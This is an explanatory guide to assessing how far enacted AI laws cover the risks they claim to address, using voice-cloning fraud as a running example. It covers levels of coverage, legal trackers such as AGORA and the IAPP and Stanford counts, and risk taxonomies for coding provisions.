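# Measuring how well enacted AI laws cover the risks they claim to address

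## What it means for a law to cover a risk

Assessing how well a body of law covers the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out which risks it addresses and to what extent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, has classified more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents on AI, most of them from the United States. Officials commonly present such documents as protection against a particular harm, and an assessor checks whether the documents provide that protection.

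People can agree that a law "covers" a risk and mean very different things by it. WJBO's *New Louisiana Law Regulates AI In Election Campaign Phone Calls* (2026) says the law is meant to protect voters from deception by AI-generated campaign messages. To check whether it covers that risk, one reader might confirm that the statute mentions such calls. A lawyer might look for who has to do what, and who can punish them if they don't. A political scientist might try to count the voters whom fake calls deceived before and after the law.

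### Instruments and risks

Governments act on AI through several kinds of document. A legislature passes statutes, and an agency writes regulations under powers that a statute gives it. A president or governor issues executive orders, which mainly direct the government's own agencies. For example, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, records the bureau's commitment to reinforcing a recent order against cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres. Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or what conduct it recommends. Each whole document of any of these kinds is an instrument, and a provision is a single section or clause that requires, forbids or sets up something.

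Binding law creates legal duties, while soft law (guidance, strategies, voluntary codes) does not. Governments issue both, so a document's coming from a government doesn't show that it is binding. According to *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-author Gutierrez found 634 soft-law programmes on AI worldwide. Government institutions created 36% of them, and only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

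The difference matters when instruments are compared. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares the EU AI Act, which is binding, with an international management standard and a US risk framework that organisations can adopt voluntarily. All three contain measures that look alike. The paper argues that when instruments differ in legal status, in whom or what they govern, or in their idea of risk, a match between two similar measures can fail without anyone noticing.

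An assessor also needs a risk taxonomy, which is an ordered list of risks. The most widely used one here comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which condenses more than 1,700 risks from earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, subdomain 1.1 is unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, 6.6 is environmental harm, and 7.6 is multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. Subdomain 4.2 is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which includes impersonating a trusted person for money.

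It is safer to record a subdomain's name and definition than its number alone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* files fraud under 4.3, an older numbering. (Fraud accounts for 329 of the 426 incidents that the tracker lists under malicious use, so the slip would be a large one.)

### Six levels of coverage

Voice cloning is a good test case because the harm is easy to picture. Arshad (2026) reported one such case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. The FBI groups these calls under "distress scams", and victims reported losing more than $5 million to such scams in 2025, according to SecureWorld.

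The table shows successive drafts of an invented legal provision to address this risk, from a remark in a preamble to a duty that lowers losses.

| Level | The invented provision | What this level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named | Preamble: "Criminals use artificial intelligence to copy the voices of family members and obtain money by fraud." | The text mentions the risk. Nobody has to do anything. |
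| 2. Described | "The Consumer Office may publish a procedure by which voice-cloning services confirm that a speaker has agreed to the copying of their voice." | A measure exists on paper. The office may ignore it, and so may the services. |
| 3. Binding | "A voice-cloning service shall obtain a speaker's recorded consent before it copies that speaker's voice." | There is a duty and a duty-bearer, the body that owes it. |
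| 4. Enforceable | The same duty, plus: "The Consumer Office may inspect consent records and seek a penalty of up to $20,000 for each voice copied without consent." | An authority can discover a breach and punish it. |
| 5. Carried out | The same text. The office employs inspectors and brings cases, and most services now keep consent records. | People act on the duty. |
| 6. Reduces harm | The same text. Losses to cloned-voice calls are lower than they would have been without the duty. | The risk itself shrinks. |

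The law's wording differs at each of the first four levels and stays the same after that. An assessor can settle those four mostly by reading the law, though the fourth takes legal judgement. The later levels require evidence from budgets, inspection logs, court records and loss figures. A legislature can make the fifth level more likely by funding inspectors and requiring a yearly report, but the wording of a law can't guarantee that inspections take place.

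A well-run law can reach the fifth level without reaching the sixth. Every commercial service might ask for consent while scammers run freely downloadable voice software on their own computers, where inspectors can't see it. The consent duty would then be fully in operation, but losses might not fall at all.

Losses are also hard to count. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI-related scams for 2025. This was the FBI's first such count, so there is no earlier year to compare it with. The true figure may be higher, because victims who don't realise a voice was synthetic won't report the scam as AI-related. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI could confirm the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. If reported losses rose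 after our invented law took effect, one explanation would be that people had become better at recognising cloned voices.

A measure can also reach a higher level without reaching the ones below it. A voluntary code, for example, can change behaviour without binding anyone. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies of voluntary environmental programmes, some of which improved outcomes where they had quality standards and clear reporting. Some firms may also comply with a statute for fear of enforcement before its regulator has hired any inspectors. It therefore makes sense to record each level separately instead of only the highest one reached.

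Most published measurements reach only the lower levels of this scale. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scored 684 US federal documents for each of the 24 MIT subdomains. A document received 1 if it left the risk out, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly and 3 if it set out governance measures with clear procedures. Fraud appeared in 160 documents, or 23%, and 62 of those received the top score, which corresponds to the second level in the table. Measures can earn that score without binding anyone, and the collection includes proposed as well as enacted documents, so some of the 62 may never have become law. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and call what they measure "documentary attention".

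*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* summarises the approach of the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who divides the evidence more coarsely into what regulators do, how regulated parties behave, and what happens to the underlying problem. He thinks the best indicators are almost always measures of the problem itself. These are also the scarcest, which is a good reason to keep the intermediate levels.

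### Gaps, overlaps and unenforceable provisions

With the levels in hand, three common complaints about AI law become precise enough to check.

A gap exists at a given level when no applicable instrument reaches that level for the risk in question. "There is a gap on voice cloning" is too vague to be right or wrong because it doesn't name a level, but a search could refute "No law in this state binds anyone with respect to voice cloning."

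An overlap exists when two or more binding provisions place duties on the same duty-bearer for the same risk. Two preambles that condemn fraud do not count as an overlap, because preambles impose no duties. *Is This Real?*, by the US law firm Wiley Rein, describes an overlap in US states, which are adding laws on AI impersonation to the older right of publicity. That right protects a person's name, likeness and voice from unauthorised commercial use. A company that clones an actor's voice for an advertisement could breach both. Overlapping duties may reinforce each other or set different conditions for the same act.

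A provision is unenforceable if it binds someone but gives nobody a workable way to detect or punish a breach. The invented consent duty was unenforceable until the legislature added inspections and penalties. A provision is unenforced if the powers exist but nobody uses them. Fixing an unenforceable provision requires an amendment, while enforcing an unused one takes money or political will.

Gaps in a rule's coverage can easily mislead, as a rule on impersonation shows. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, finalised a rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses. It also proposed extending the rule to individuals. Under the text quoted in Mintz's *Proposed FTC Rule Would Hold AI Companies Liable for "Deepfake" Impersonation Scams* (2024), nobody could "materially and falsely pose as, directly or by implication, an individual".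 A companion proposal would have covered suppliers who knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their products for impersonation. In its December 2024 hearing notice, the FTC shelved the supplier proposal but kept considering the ban on impersonating individuals. When the FTC (2026) asked in September 2026 whether the rule should also address the role of platforms, the rule's title still referred only to government and businesses.

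The wording of the 2024 rule does not cover a caller who imitates someone's daughter, so an assessor who read only that text would record a gap at the binding level. But the hearing notice also quotes the FTC's view that section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on deceptive practices, already prohibits deceptive impersonation of individuals. If so, the conduct was unlawful all along. A specific rule still adds something at the enforceable level because, as Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today* explains, it allows the FTC to seek civil penalties.

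### Coverage and adequacy

A law can cover a risk in great detail and still be inadequate. To be adequate, the law as a whole must reduce the risk to a stated acceptable level in practice.

The impersonation rule is detailed, binding and enforceable, and the FTC uses it. The FTC says it has taken down 19 websites that impersonated it and won more than $80 million in redress for consumers since the rule took effect in 2024, Newsroom America reported in October 2026. Yet the FBI puts losses to government impersonation in 2025 alone at $797.9 million, and AARP, the US association for older people, says government and business impersonation scams are still growing rapidly.

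These figures do not prove that the rule has failed. Losses might have grown faster without it, and the figures for redress and losses come from different agencies that count different things. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014), Coglianese warns that isolating the effects of a particular regulatory procedure takes careful research, since outcomes can change for other reasons. The same caution applies to prosecutions. WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports federal charges against three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives. The charges are good evidence that officials are acting on the law, but they do not show whether such schemes have become less common.

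An AI statute that doesn't mention a risk isn't necessarily inadequate, because other law may already cover that risk. For example, the Federal Communications Commission has confirmed that existing restrictions on robocalls extend to AI-generated voices, according to Courthouse News.

Judging whether a law is adequate also requires a threshold, and for AI there is no agreed one. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* contrasts this with banking, where the Basel Accords translate the goal of safe banks into numbers that an auditor can check. Legislatures rarely decide whether, for example, $5 million a year in distress scams is tolerable, or only $500,000. Without such a figure, an assessor can report a law's coverage at each level but has no basis for calling it adequate.

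### The law's own claims

Legislatures state their aims for a law in predictable places. Many statutes open with a purpose clause, which states the aim, or with findings, which set out the facts the legislature believed it was responding to. EU legislation begins with numbered recitals that give its reasons. Presidents and governors publish signing statements, and agencies explain their rules in official notices and press releases. Lawyers tend to skim these passages because they seldom create duties of their own, but an assessor needs to read them to find the promises to test.

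The impersonation rule came with two stated aims. In the FTC's press release, its chair, Lina Khan, spoke of "protecting Americans from impersonator fraud". The formal statement that accompanied the rule, as quoted by JD Supra, set the more modest aim of a faster "path for recovery of money for injured consumers". The $80 million in redress suggests success at the modest aim, while rising losses suggest trouble with the broad one. An assessor who chooses between the two aims after seeing these results can therefore reach whichever verdict is more convenient.

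The assessor should therefore start by recording each claim's exact words, where they appear, the risk, the people the law is meant to protect and the change it promises. Each claim also implies a level. A promise to protect people belongs at the sixth level, and a promise of a new legal remedy at the fourth. Claims should come from the lawmakers themselves. For example, *Gov. Green signs bills targeting 'deepfakes'* (Maui News, 2026) links deepfakes to identity theft, fraud, election interference and cyberbullying. Because this list comes from a newspaper, the assessor would have to check the bills or the Hawaii governor's own words to see which of these harms the state undertook to address.

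It is fairer to judge each law by the risks it claims to address, and the whole body of law by an outside taxonomy of risks, than to use either standard alone. Using only a law's own claims would let a legislature score perfectly by promising very little. A fraud statute would lose marks for ignoring environmental harm if only the taxonomy were used.

With the claims on paper, the work goes in this order:

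1. Collect the instruments, and keep those in force apart from proposals.
2. List the risks, both those the law claims to address and those in the outside taxonomy.
3. Code each provision: which risk it concerns, what it requires and of whom.
4. Score the coverage of each risk, level by level.
5. Check other law before calling any blank a gap.
6. Test whether someone could enforce each binding provision as written.
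7. Test practice: whether regulators use their powers, whether duty-bearers comply and what has happened to the harm.
8. Test the law on cases, such as the faked kidnapping, and ask at each point whose duty applied.
9. Report the findings, with the level and the set of instruments behind each one.

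## Collecting the laws: the trackers and archives compared

An assessment starts with collecting the laws, almost always from an existing tracker, which is a list or database of AI laws and policies. Several organisations maintain trackers, but their counts differ widely. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that Congress enacted 147 AI-related laws between January 2020 and March 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of AI, counts 25 for the United States from 2016 to 2025.

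Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counts as one law. Congress puts many AI measures in very large bills on other subjects, such as the annual act that authorises defence spending. CSET's staff split such an act into separate documents for its AI-related parts, while Stanford counts the whole act once. Both methods are defensible, but a total that mixed them would be meaningless.

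### What each tracker holds

CSET's archive is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. Its compilers work with researchers at Purdue University and set out their rules in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Policy Navigator, which holds policies from more than 80 countries (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, runs the *Global AI Legislation Tracker* and the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker*. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps lists of AI bills in US states. MultiState, a government-relations firm, publishes its own state totals in *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

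| Source | What gets in | Unit | Text and legal status | Updates and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA, from the Emerging Technology Observatory | Laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly address AI; thorough only for US federal documents since 2020 | Document, with very large acts split up | Unofficial full text; proposed, enacted or defunct | Continuous, with dated versions; over 1,000 documents in March 2026 |
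| AI Policy Navigator, from the OECD | National AI policies and instruments | Policy or instrument, filed by country | Status, but no record of individual duties | Live website; 89 profiles in 2026 |
| Global tracker, from the IAPP | Selected jurisdictions, and not every initiative in them | Jurisdiction | Commentary on laws and policies | Periodic; latest full update reported in February 2026 |
| State tracker, from the IAPP | US state bills that apply to private organisations across sectors | Bill | Status, with links to official pages | Revised for the 2026 sessions |
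| AI legislation lists, from NCSL | AI bills in US states | Bill | Status and a short summary | By legislative session |
| AI Index, from Stanford HAI | Enacted laws only: national laws in the G20, and US state laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence" | Law, however many AI provisions it has | Counts and maps, with a few laws described | Yearly; 150 state laws for 2025 |
| State totals, from MultiState | AI-related state bills | Bill | Introduced or enacted | Yearly report; 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025 |

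All of these publish in English, and AGORA's holdings are mostly English-language documents too.

The Navigator is useful for checking whether a country has an AI law, but it is a poor guide to who must do what under that law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the Navigator and similar inventories list instruments and their status but not the duties they impose. They used the Navigator for initial orientation, then consulted official gazettes and statute databases.

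The IAPP's state tracker leaves out laws limited to one sector, so it probably omits Louisiana's law on AI-generated campaign calls. This gap matters more each year because legislatures have been moving from broad laws to narrow ones. In *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, the IAPP acknowledges that the tracker misses many of the trends in areas such as chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing. For the bills that do appear, a chart marks the broad kinds of duty in each, but two bills marked for the same kind may impose quite different obligations.

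NCSL's lists can mislead in a similar way. NCSL has kept separate lists for some technologies, including deepfakes and facial recognition, so someone who searches only the general AI list for voice-cloning laws could wrongly conclude that there are none.

Stanford's researchers searched the websites of all 50 state legislatures and kept only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". They acknowledge that this method probably misses some relevant laws. The count excludes, for example, a statute on "synthetic media" that never uses the phrase. Their international figures come from Digital Policy Alert, a monitor of digital regulation, and cover only the G20, so they leave out nine of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied.

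The choice of rule can change a trend as well as a total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 131 state laws for 2024, and Stanford's count for 2025 was 150, an increase of about 15%. MultiState's count rose from 99 to 144 over the same period, an increase of 45%. The two totals for 2025 are close, but only a law-by-law comparison of the lists could show whether the two teams found the same laws.

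Some collections leave out soft law. The Law Library of Congress's survey of AI legislation around the world includes only adopted or proposed instruments with legal effect, according to The Living Library's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Around the World*. An assessor can use the survey to find out what binds people, but not whether an agency has published advice.

### How documents get into AGORA

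Hung and colleagues' study and the MIT classification both started from AGORA, so its entry rules limit what either could find. The basic rule is that a document must "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains how screeners apply "directly" and "substantively".

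AGORA doesn't count a document as addressing AI substantively if it mentions AI only in passing or in text without legal effect, such as a bill's findings. It would therefore exclude an act that mentions voice cloning only in its preamble. This means AGORA undercounts the first of the six levels by design.

Because of the word "directly," AGORA excludes most laws that predate modern machine learning, even those broad enough to govern it. It excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes a federal guidance document that applies the Act to discriminatory AI. By the same logic, it excludes the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices but could include a later rule applying that ban to AI. Arnold and colleagues explain that older law bearing on AI is potentially unbounded, and that people can argue about whether any given statute applies. Excluding it is a sensible way to keep the archive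 manageable, but it means that nobody can establish a gap in the law as a whole from AGORA alone. Arnold and colleagues say AGORA can't replace a careful analysis of the law for a particular region or sector.

The exact wording matters less than it does in Stanford's state count. Screeners generally admit documents about machine learning or algorithmic decision-making even if the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't appear, and laws on synthetic media can qualify. The rule also admits some documents in which AI is a minor topic. For example, the collection that Hung and colleagues used includes an enacted section of a flood-forecasting act that concerns a hydrology fellowship programme and discusses AI as a possible research priority.

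The archive covers US federal law much better than anything else. When it launched in July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated instruments were federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The Emerging Technology Observatory now aims to include every federal law and regulation on AI enacted or proposed since 2020, and every enacted executive order, with a lag of no more than a few months. It adds other federal agency documents if they attract major popular or scholarly interest. It collects state and foreign documents ad hoc, so a comparison of California with Texas, or of the United States with Japan, would partly reflect which documents the staff happened to collect.

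After adding a document, the staff usually divide it into segments, and a language model drafts summaries of the whole document and each segment. A human annotator corrects the drafts and decides which of 77 tags apply. The tags cover risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and areas of application. The annotator considers only operative text (text with practical effect). A second person then reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the annotator.

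Arnold and colleagues tested this process by giving 21 instruments to two separate pairs of annotators. Agreement averaged 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1, so an assessor who relies on a single tag should check that tag's score.

The test covered tagging, however, not the earlier decision about whether to include a document. In 2024 a single screener made that decision and was encouraged to consult colleagues about hard cases. This step is more worrying for someone looking for gaps, because a reviewer may catch a wrong tag, but a wrongly excluded law leaves no annotated record to review.

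Records go public as soon as a screener admits them, before anyone has annotated them. The dataset has fields to mark annotated records, validated records and unreviewed machine output, and an assessor should filter on all of them. The field definitions are also worth reading. The definition for the column headed "Primarily applies to the public sector" refers to documents that apply mainly to the *private* sector, so anyone filtering by the heading would get the opposite of what they wanted.

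### Dead bills and revoked orders

AGORA labels each document as proposed, enacted or defunct. MIT's team used a language model to separate hard law from soft law, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that 43% of the hard-law documents are enacted, 46% are defunct and the rest are proposals. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary by learnbydoingwithsteven, gives the shares in the team's April 2026 report as 44% enacted, 43% defunct and 12% proposed. In both sets of figures, more than half of the hard-law documents are defunct or only proposed, and so not binding. The two sets may come from different snapshots of the archive.

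"Hard law" here describes the form of a text, so a bill that would create enforceable duties counts as hard law even if it failed to pass.

Most bills fail. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, by MultiState's count, and about 12% became law that year. New York lawmakers introduced 30 bills on government use of AI, and few passed, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*. Sponsors often reintroduce a failed bill in the next session, so an archive can contain the same unsuccessful idea several times.

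Here is how that can mislead. Suppose an assessor searches a tracker for documents on cloned-voice fraud in an invented state and finds six.

| Invented document | What the text provides | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Consent Bill, 2024 | Voice-cloning services must obtain the speaker's consent | Died at the end of the session |
| Voice Consent Bill, 2025 | The same text | Died at the end of the session |
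| Governor's order, 2023 | State agencies must call back before paying anyone who asks by telephone | Revoked in 2025 |
| Cloned Voice Fraud Bill, 2026 | Higher penalties for fraud with a cloned voice | Pending |
| Synthetic Voice Act, 2026 | Voice-cloning services must label their output | Enacted; takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| Consumer Office advice, 2024 | Families should agree on a code word | Current, but not binding |

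Counting all six documents overstates how well the risk is covered, because only the advice about code words is in operation on 1 December 2026. The six address the services, the agencies and the criminals, and five are in binding form. But two are dead bills and one is a revoked order, and none of the remaining three contains the consent duty or the call-back duty. Of those three, the pending bill may never pass, and the Synthetic Voice Act is law but no service has to comply with it until July.

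No AI-specific provision in this state yet binds anyone with respect to cloned-voice fraud, though ordinary fraud law presumably applies.

An enacted law may not yet be in force, as the Synthetic Voice Act shows. AGORA's definition of "enacted" includes documents that will take effect later. Among real laws, New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*. California's amendments to its AI Transparency Act start on the same day, with further provisions in 2028. Dates can also change. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI act in May 2024, and the next year the state postponed its key compliance dates to mid-2026. An assessor needs an effective date for each provision and has to check it again just before publishing.

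The "defunct" label, by contrast, covers too much. Because there are only three statuses, a bill that never left committee gets the same label as an order that agencies followed for a year. AGORA's documented fields include the dates of proposal and latest status but no separate date of enactment, so an assessor has to look elsewhere to find out whether a defunct document was ever law. Assessors need to know this to work out which duties applied on the day of a past incident.

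Executive orders need particular care because a president can withdraw them without Congress. Stanford HAI notes that a new order in January 2025 rescinded earlier federal directives on AI. Revoking an order does not repeal regulations that agencies made under separate statutory powers, so each document that grew out of the order needs its own check. In a December 2025 order, the White House directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but those laws remain in force until a court blocks them, Congress overrides them or the state repeals them.

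It's best to keep defunct documents in a separate file, where they don't count as coverage, instead of deleting them. They show which measures legislators considered and did not adopt, which helps explain a gap.

### What a blank can tell you

Removing dead documents corrects for laws that only appear to exist, but laws that exist and are missing from a tracker are harder to spot. If a tracker has no entry on voice cloning for some state, the state may have no such law. The same gap would appear if nobody searched that state, a screener judged the law too narrow, the law passed too recently to be recorded, or the statute uses the term "digital replica" and the search was for "artificial intelligence".

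Most trackers can't separate these cases because their staff record what they find but not where they looked. Schwab and colleagues used a fixed search procedure to record confirmed absences, meaning blanks backed by a complete search. They found no earlier work that had done this.

How much a missing entry shows depends on how the laws were collected. The Emerging Technology Observatory tries to include every federal AI statute since 2020 in AGORA, so if AGORA has no such statute on a topic, there is a fair chance that none exists. A missing state law is almost no evidence, because the Observatory has not tried to collect all state laws. Stanford's zeros for Missouri and Rhode Island come from searches of the legislatures' websites, but they are evidence only about whether each state has enacted a law containing one particular phrase.

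### Checks for a sound collection

The first check is whether the assessor used a dated snapshot, because trackers change constantly and a reader can't retrieve the version behind an undated citation of "AGORA". *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes MIT's October 2025 pilot, which covered just over 950 documents. The current map covers more than 1,000, from a snapshot that the MIT AI Risk Initiative took on 23 March 2026.

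Version 1.24.0 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), dated 16 January 2026, is still available, although the Observatory had reached version 1.30.0 by 16 June. Each file comes with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so a reader can confirm that they have the same file as the assessor.

The date on which a collection is frozen can change the findings. On 1 July 2026, 21 states had not yet enacted an AI law that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Ten were still in session, including California, where observers widely expected new laws before the end of the year. Federal bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, so a collection frozen in December could contain many "proposed" documents that are defunct a month later.

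Policymakers tend to want collections that are kept up to date. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants most often asked for live governance maps, because AI governance can change in a single week. Schwab and colleagues keep revising a live database and also deposit versioned snapshots of it. Their published figures all refer to the data as of 30 July 2026.

The next step is to check the official text. AGORA's copies are unofficial and, according to its documentation, may be out of date, particularly for bills that were not final when they were collected. Stanford HAI reports that legislators removed most of the private-sector obligations from Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act before it passed in 2025. Someone coding from the early text would record duties on companies that the law doesn't contain. Schwab and colleagues verified every instrument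 against its authoritative text and accepted no summaries or news reports as sources.

The collection also needs its own version history, with each instrument's text as enacted, every later amendment and the dates on which each version applied. If new text overwrites the old, researchers can't use the collection to tell what the law required last year.

Finally, the assessor should check the collection for completeness against an independent second source. AGORA's screeners look for candidates in the IAPP's global tracker and the OECD's database, among other places, so agreement between AGORA and either of those is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. Better sources are legislatures' own websites and, for regulations, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Local experts can help with foreign law. Schwab and colleagues used the same set of search terms everywhere,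 translated into the language of the source, and then asked an outside expert to review the results for each jurisdiction.

An assessor can start checking how complete a collection is with a sample. Suppose the assessor picks 40 relevant laws at random from a legislature's website and finds 34 of them in the collection. That suggests the collection is missing roughly 15% of the relevant laws. The six missing laws may also have something in common. If five of them concern deepfakes, the search terms are probably inadequate, and the assessor should fix them and search again before reporting any gap in the coverage of impersonation.

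## Listing the risks and coding the provisions

Even with a complete collection of laws, an assessor can't find gaps in coverage without a list of risks. Someone then has to code the laws, which means reading them and recording which risks each one addresses. Both steps involve choices that can change the result even if the laws stay the same.

### Where lists of risks come from

Most of the risk figures so far use the list in *The AI Risk Repository*, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) assembled at MIT. The March 2026 version draws on 74 existing frameworks. To sort the risks, the team started with the six broad areas of a taxonomy of language-model risks that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. The risks that didn't fit were mostly failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and races between developers or weak governance. The team revised the categories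 and tried again, and after several rounds had the present domains and subdomains.

A risk can get a row on this list even if no legislature has mentioned it. Only 3% of the frameworks discuss the welfare of AI systems and 7% discuss multi-agent risks, yet both have a subdomain. That makes the taxonomy good for finding gaps. But the team left out single-sector frameworks and anything not in English, so a hazard specific to medical imaging, for example, may have no row. One reviewer sorted each risk, consulting colleagues where needed, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. The list also doesn't show how likely or severe each risk is.

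*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) takes the opposite approach and builds its list of risks from the rules themselves. Its team recorded every risk explicitly named in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and in 16 company acceptable-use policies. The resulting taxonomy, AIR 2024, has four tiers, which contain 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, from broadest to most specific.

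Some lists contain only what governments and companies do about AI, and no harms. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) proposes a taxonomy of protective measures. Ready Research's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, a similar draft list, includes a category for system documentation. Japan's AI Safety Institute lists 15 activities, including red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Tanner and colleagues describe a governance map that plots instruments against themes such as transparency and accountability.

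Lists of functions, such as documentation, testing and reporting, are easy to apply to statutes because statutes consist largely of instructions to do these things, and a coder can match them without guessing their purpose. But a tick beside "documentation" doesn't show which risk a provision addresses. A law could get that tick by requiring voice-cloning services to publish their energy use, even if it did nothing about fraud. Functions work better as a second column beside the risk, so that an entry reads "fraud: consent records".

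### How the list decides the answer

Every category in AIR 2024 comes from at least one of the 24 policies, so none of the 314 categories can be missing from all of them. An assessor who scored the same policies against the list would therefore conclude that every risk has a rule in at least one policy. Comparing the policies with each other can still reveal gaps. For example, a US executive order of October 2023 mentioned harm to workers, but no company policy did. That category exists only because the team included the order, so without it they would not have found this gap.

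Dividing some risks more finely than others can skew a coverage percentage. AIR 2024 gets 72 privacy categories by crossing types of violation with types of data, and 60 discrimination categories by crossing discriminatory acts with protected characteristics. Together these make up 42% of its categories. A statute that dealt thoroughly with only privacy and discrimination could therefore count as covering 42% of AI risks. On the MIT list, the same statute would cover three of the 24 subdomains, or about 13%.

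A coarse list has the opposite problem. This table uses Hung and colleagues' counts for one MIT domain, "socioeconomic and environmental harm", in their 684 US federal documents.

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 36 | 7 |
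| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

At least 39% of the documents address socioeconomic and environmental harm, one of the seven domains. Most of those mentions concern weak oversight and races between AI developers. Someone who worked only with the domains could miss that jobs, inequality and the environment barely appear.

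Even 24 rows can be too few for a particular claim. MIT's definition of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" includes impersonation for money, but also plagiarism, blackmail and the creation of sexual imagery. A bill against sexual deepfakes therefore counts under fraud, and some of the 160 federal documents in that row may not concern voice cloning at all. An assessor testing a promise about voice cloning has to add a narrower row beneath the MIT one.

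Lists also go out of date. In Hung and colleagues' collection, only four subdomains appear in more than 30% of the documents: system security, governance failure, lack of robustness and competitive dynamics. All four belong to the groups of risks that didn't fit the 2022 taxonomy, so a study that used that taxonomy unchanged would have had no category for the risks that federal documents mention most. MIT's list had 23 subdomains in August 2024, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. The subdomain added since then is probably multi-agent risks, the last entry on the current list. A study that used the earlier version couldn't have found, as Hung and colleagues did, that only nine federal documents mention these risks.

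It helps to choose one version of the list at the start and add an "other" row for provisions that match none of the listed risks. If many similar provisions end up in that row, the assessor has to add a category for them and recheck the laws already coded.

The version also matters for numbering, since fraud is 4.3 in the March 2026 taxonomy but 4.2 in Hung and colleagues' study. Their appendix also swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks, putting the text about cyber weapons under "fraud". The counts of 160 and 112 documents stand if the error is only in the table, but some of those documents may belong in the other row if the language model that coded them was given the swapped definitions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* makes a similar error, listing environmental harm as 3.2, which is the number for pollution of the *information* ecosystem.

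### Documents or provisions

The MIT project gives each document one score for each risk, presumably to limit the work. Coding 684 documents for 24 risks already takes 16,416 judgements, and if the average document had 20 provisions, coding each provision separately would take more than 328,000.

However, document scores leave out much of what someone needs to judge whether a law is adequate. Suppose an act sets out a detailed call-back procedure for state agencies but only urges companies to be careful. It gets the top score for fraud because of the agency procedure, and the score doesn't show that the act requires nothing of companies. The scores also don't reflect a document's importance. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow document and a major executive action count equally in their totals.

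Provision-level coding solves this but requires a rule about what counts as one provision, since clauses depend on each other. A hypothetical voice-cloning act might require the speaker's consent in section 3, exempt services with fewer than a million users in section 7, and set the penalty in section 9. A coder who read only section 3 would overstate the protection. The most workable unit is a single duty, meaning one duty-bearer and one required or forbidden act, together with every clause that defines, limits or enforces that duty.

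*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) includes instructions for a language model that human coders could also use. The model had to extract items in which a specific actor performs a defined action on a specified object, and to treat a different actor or action as a separate item. For each item, it had to give a page number and a verbatim excerpt, and if its confidence in the category was below 0.6, it also had to name the next best category. Two coders who disagree can use records like these to check whether they read different text or categorized the same text differently.

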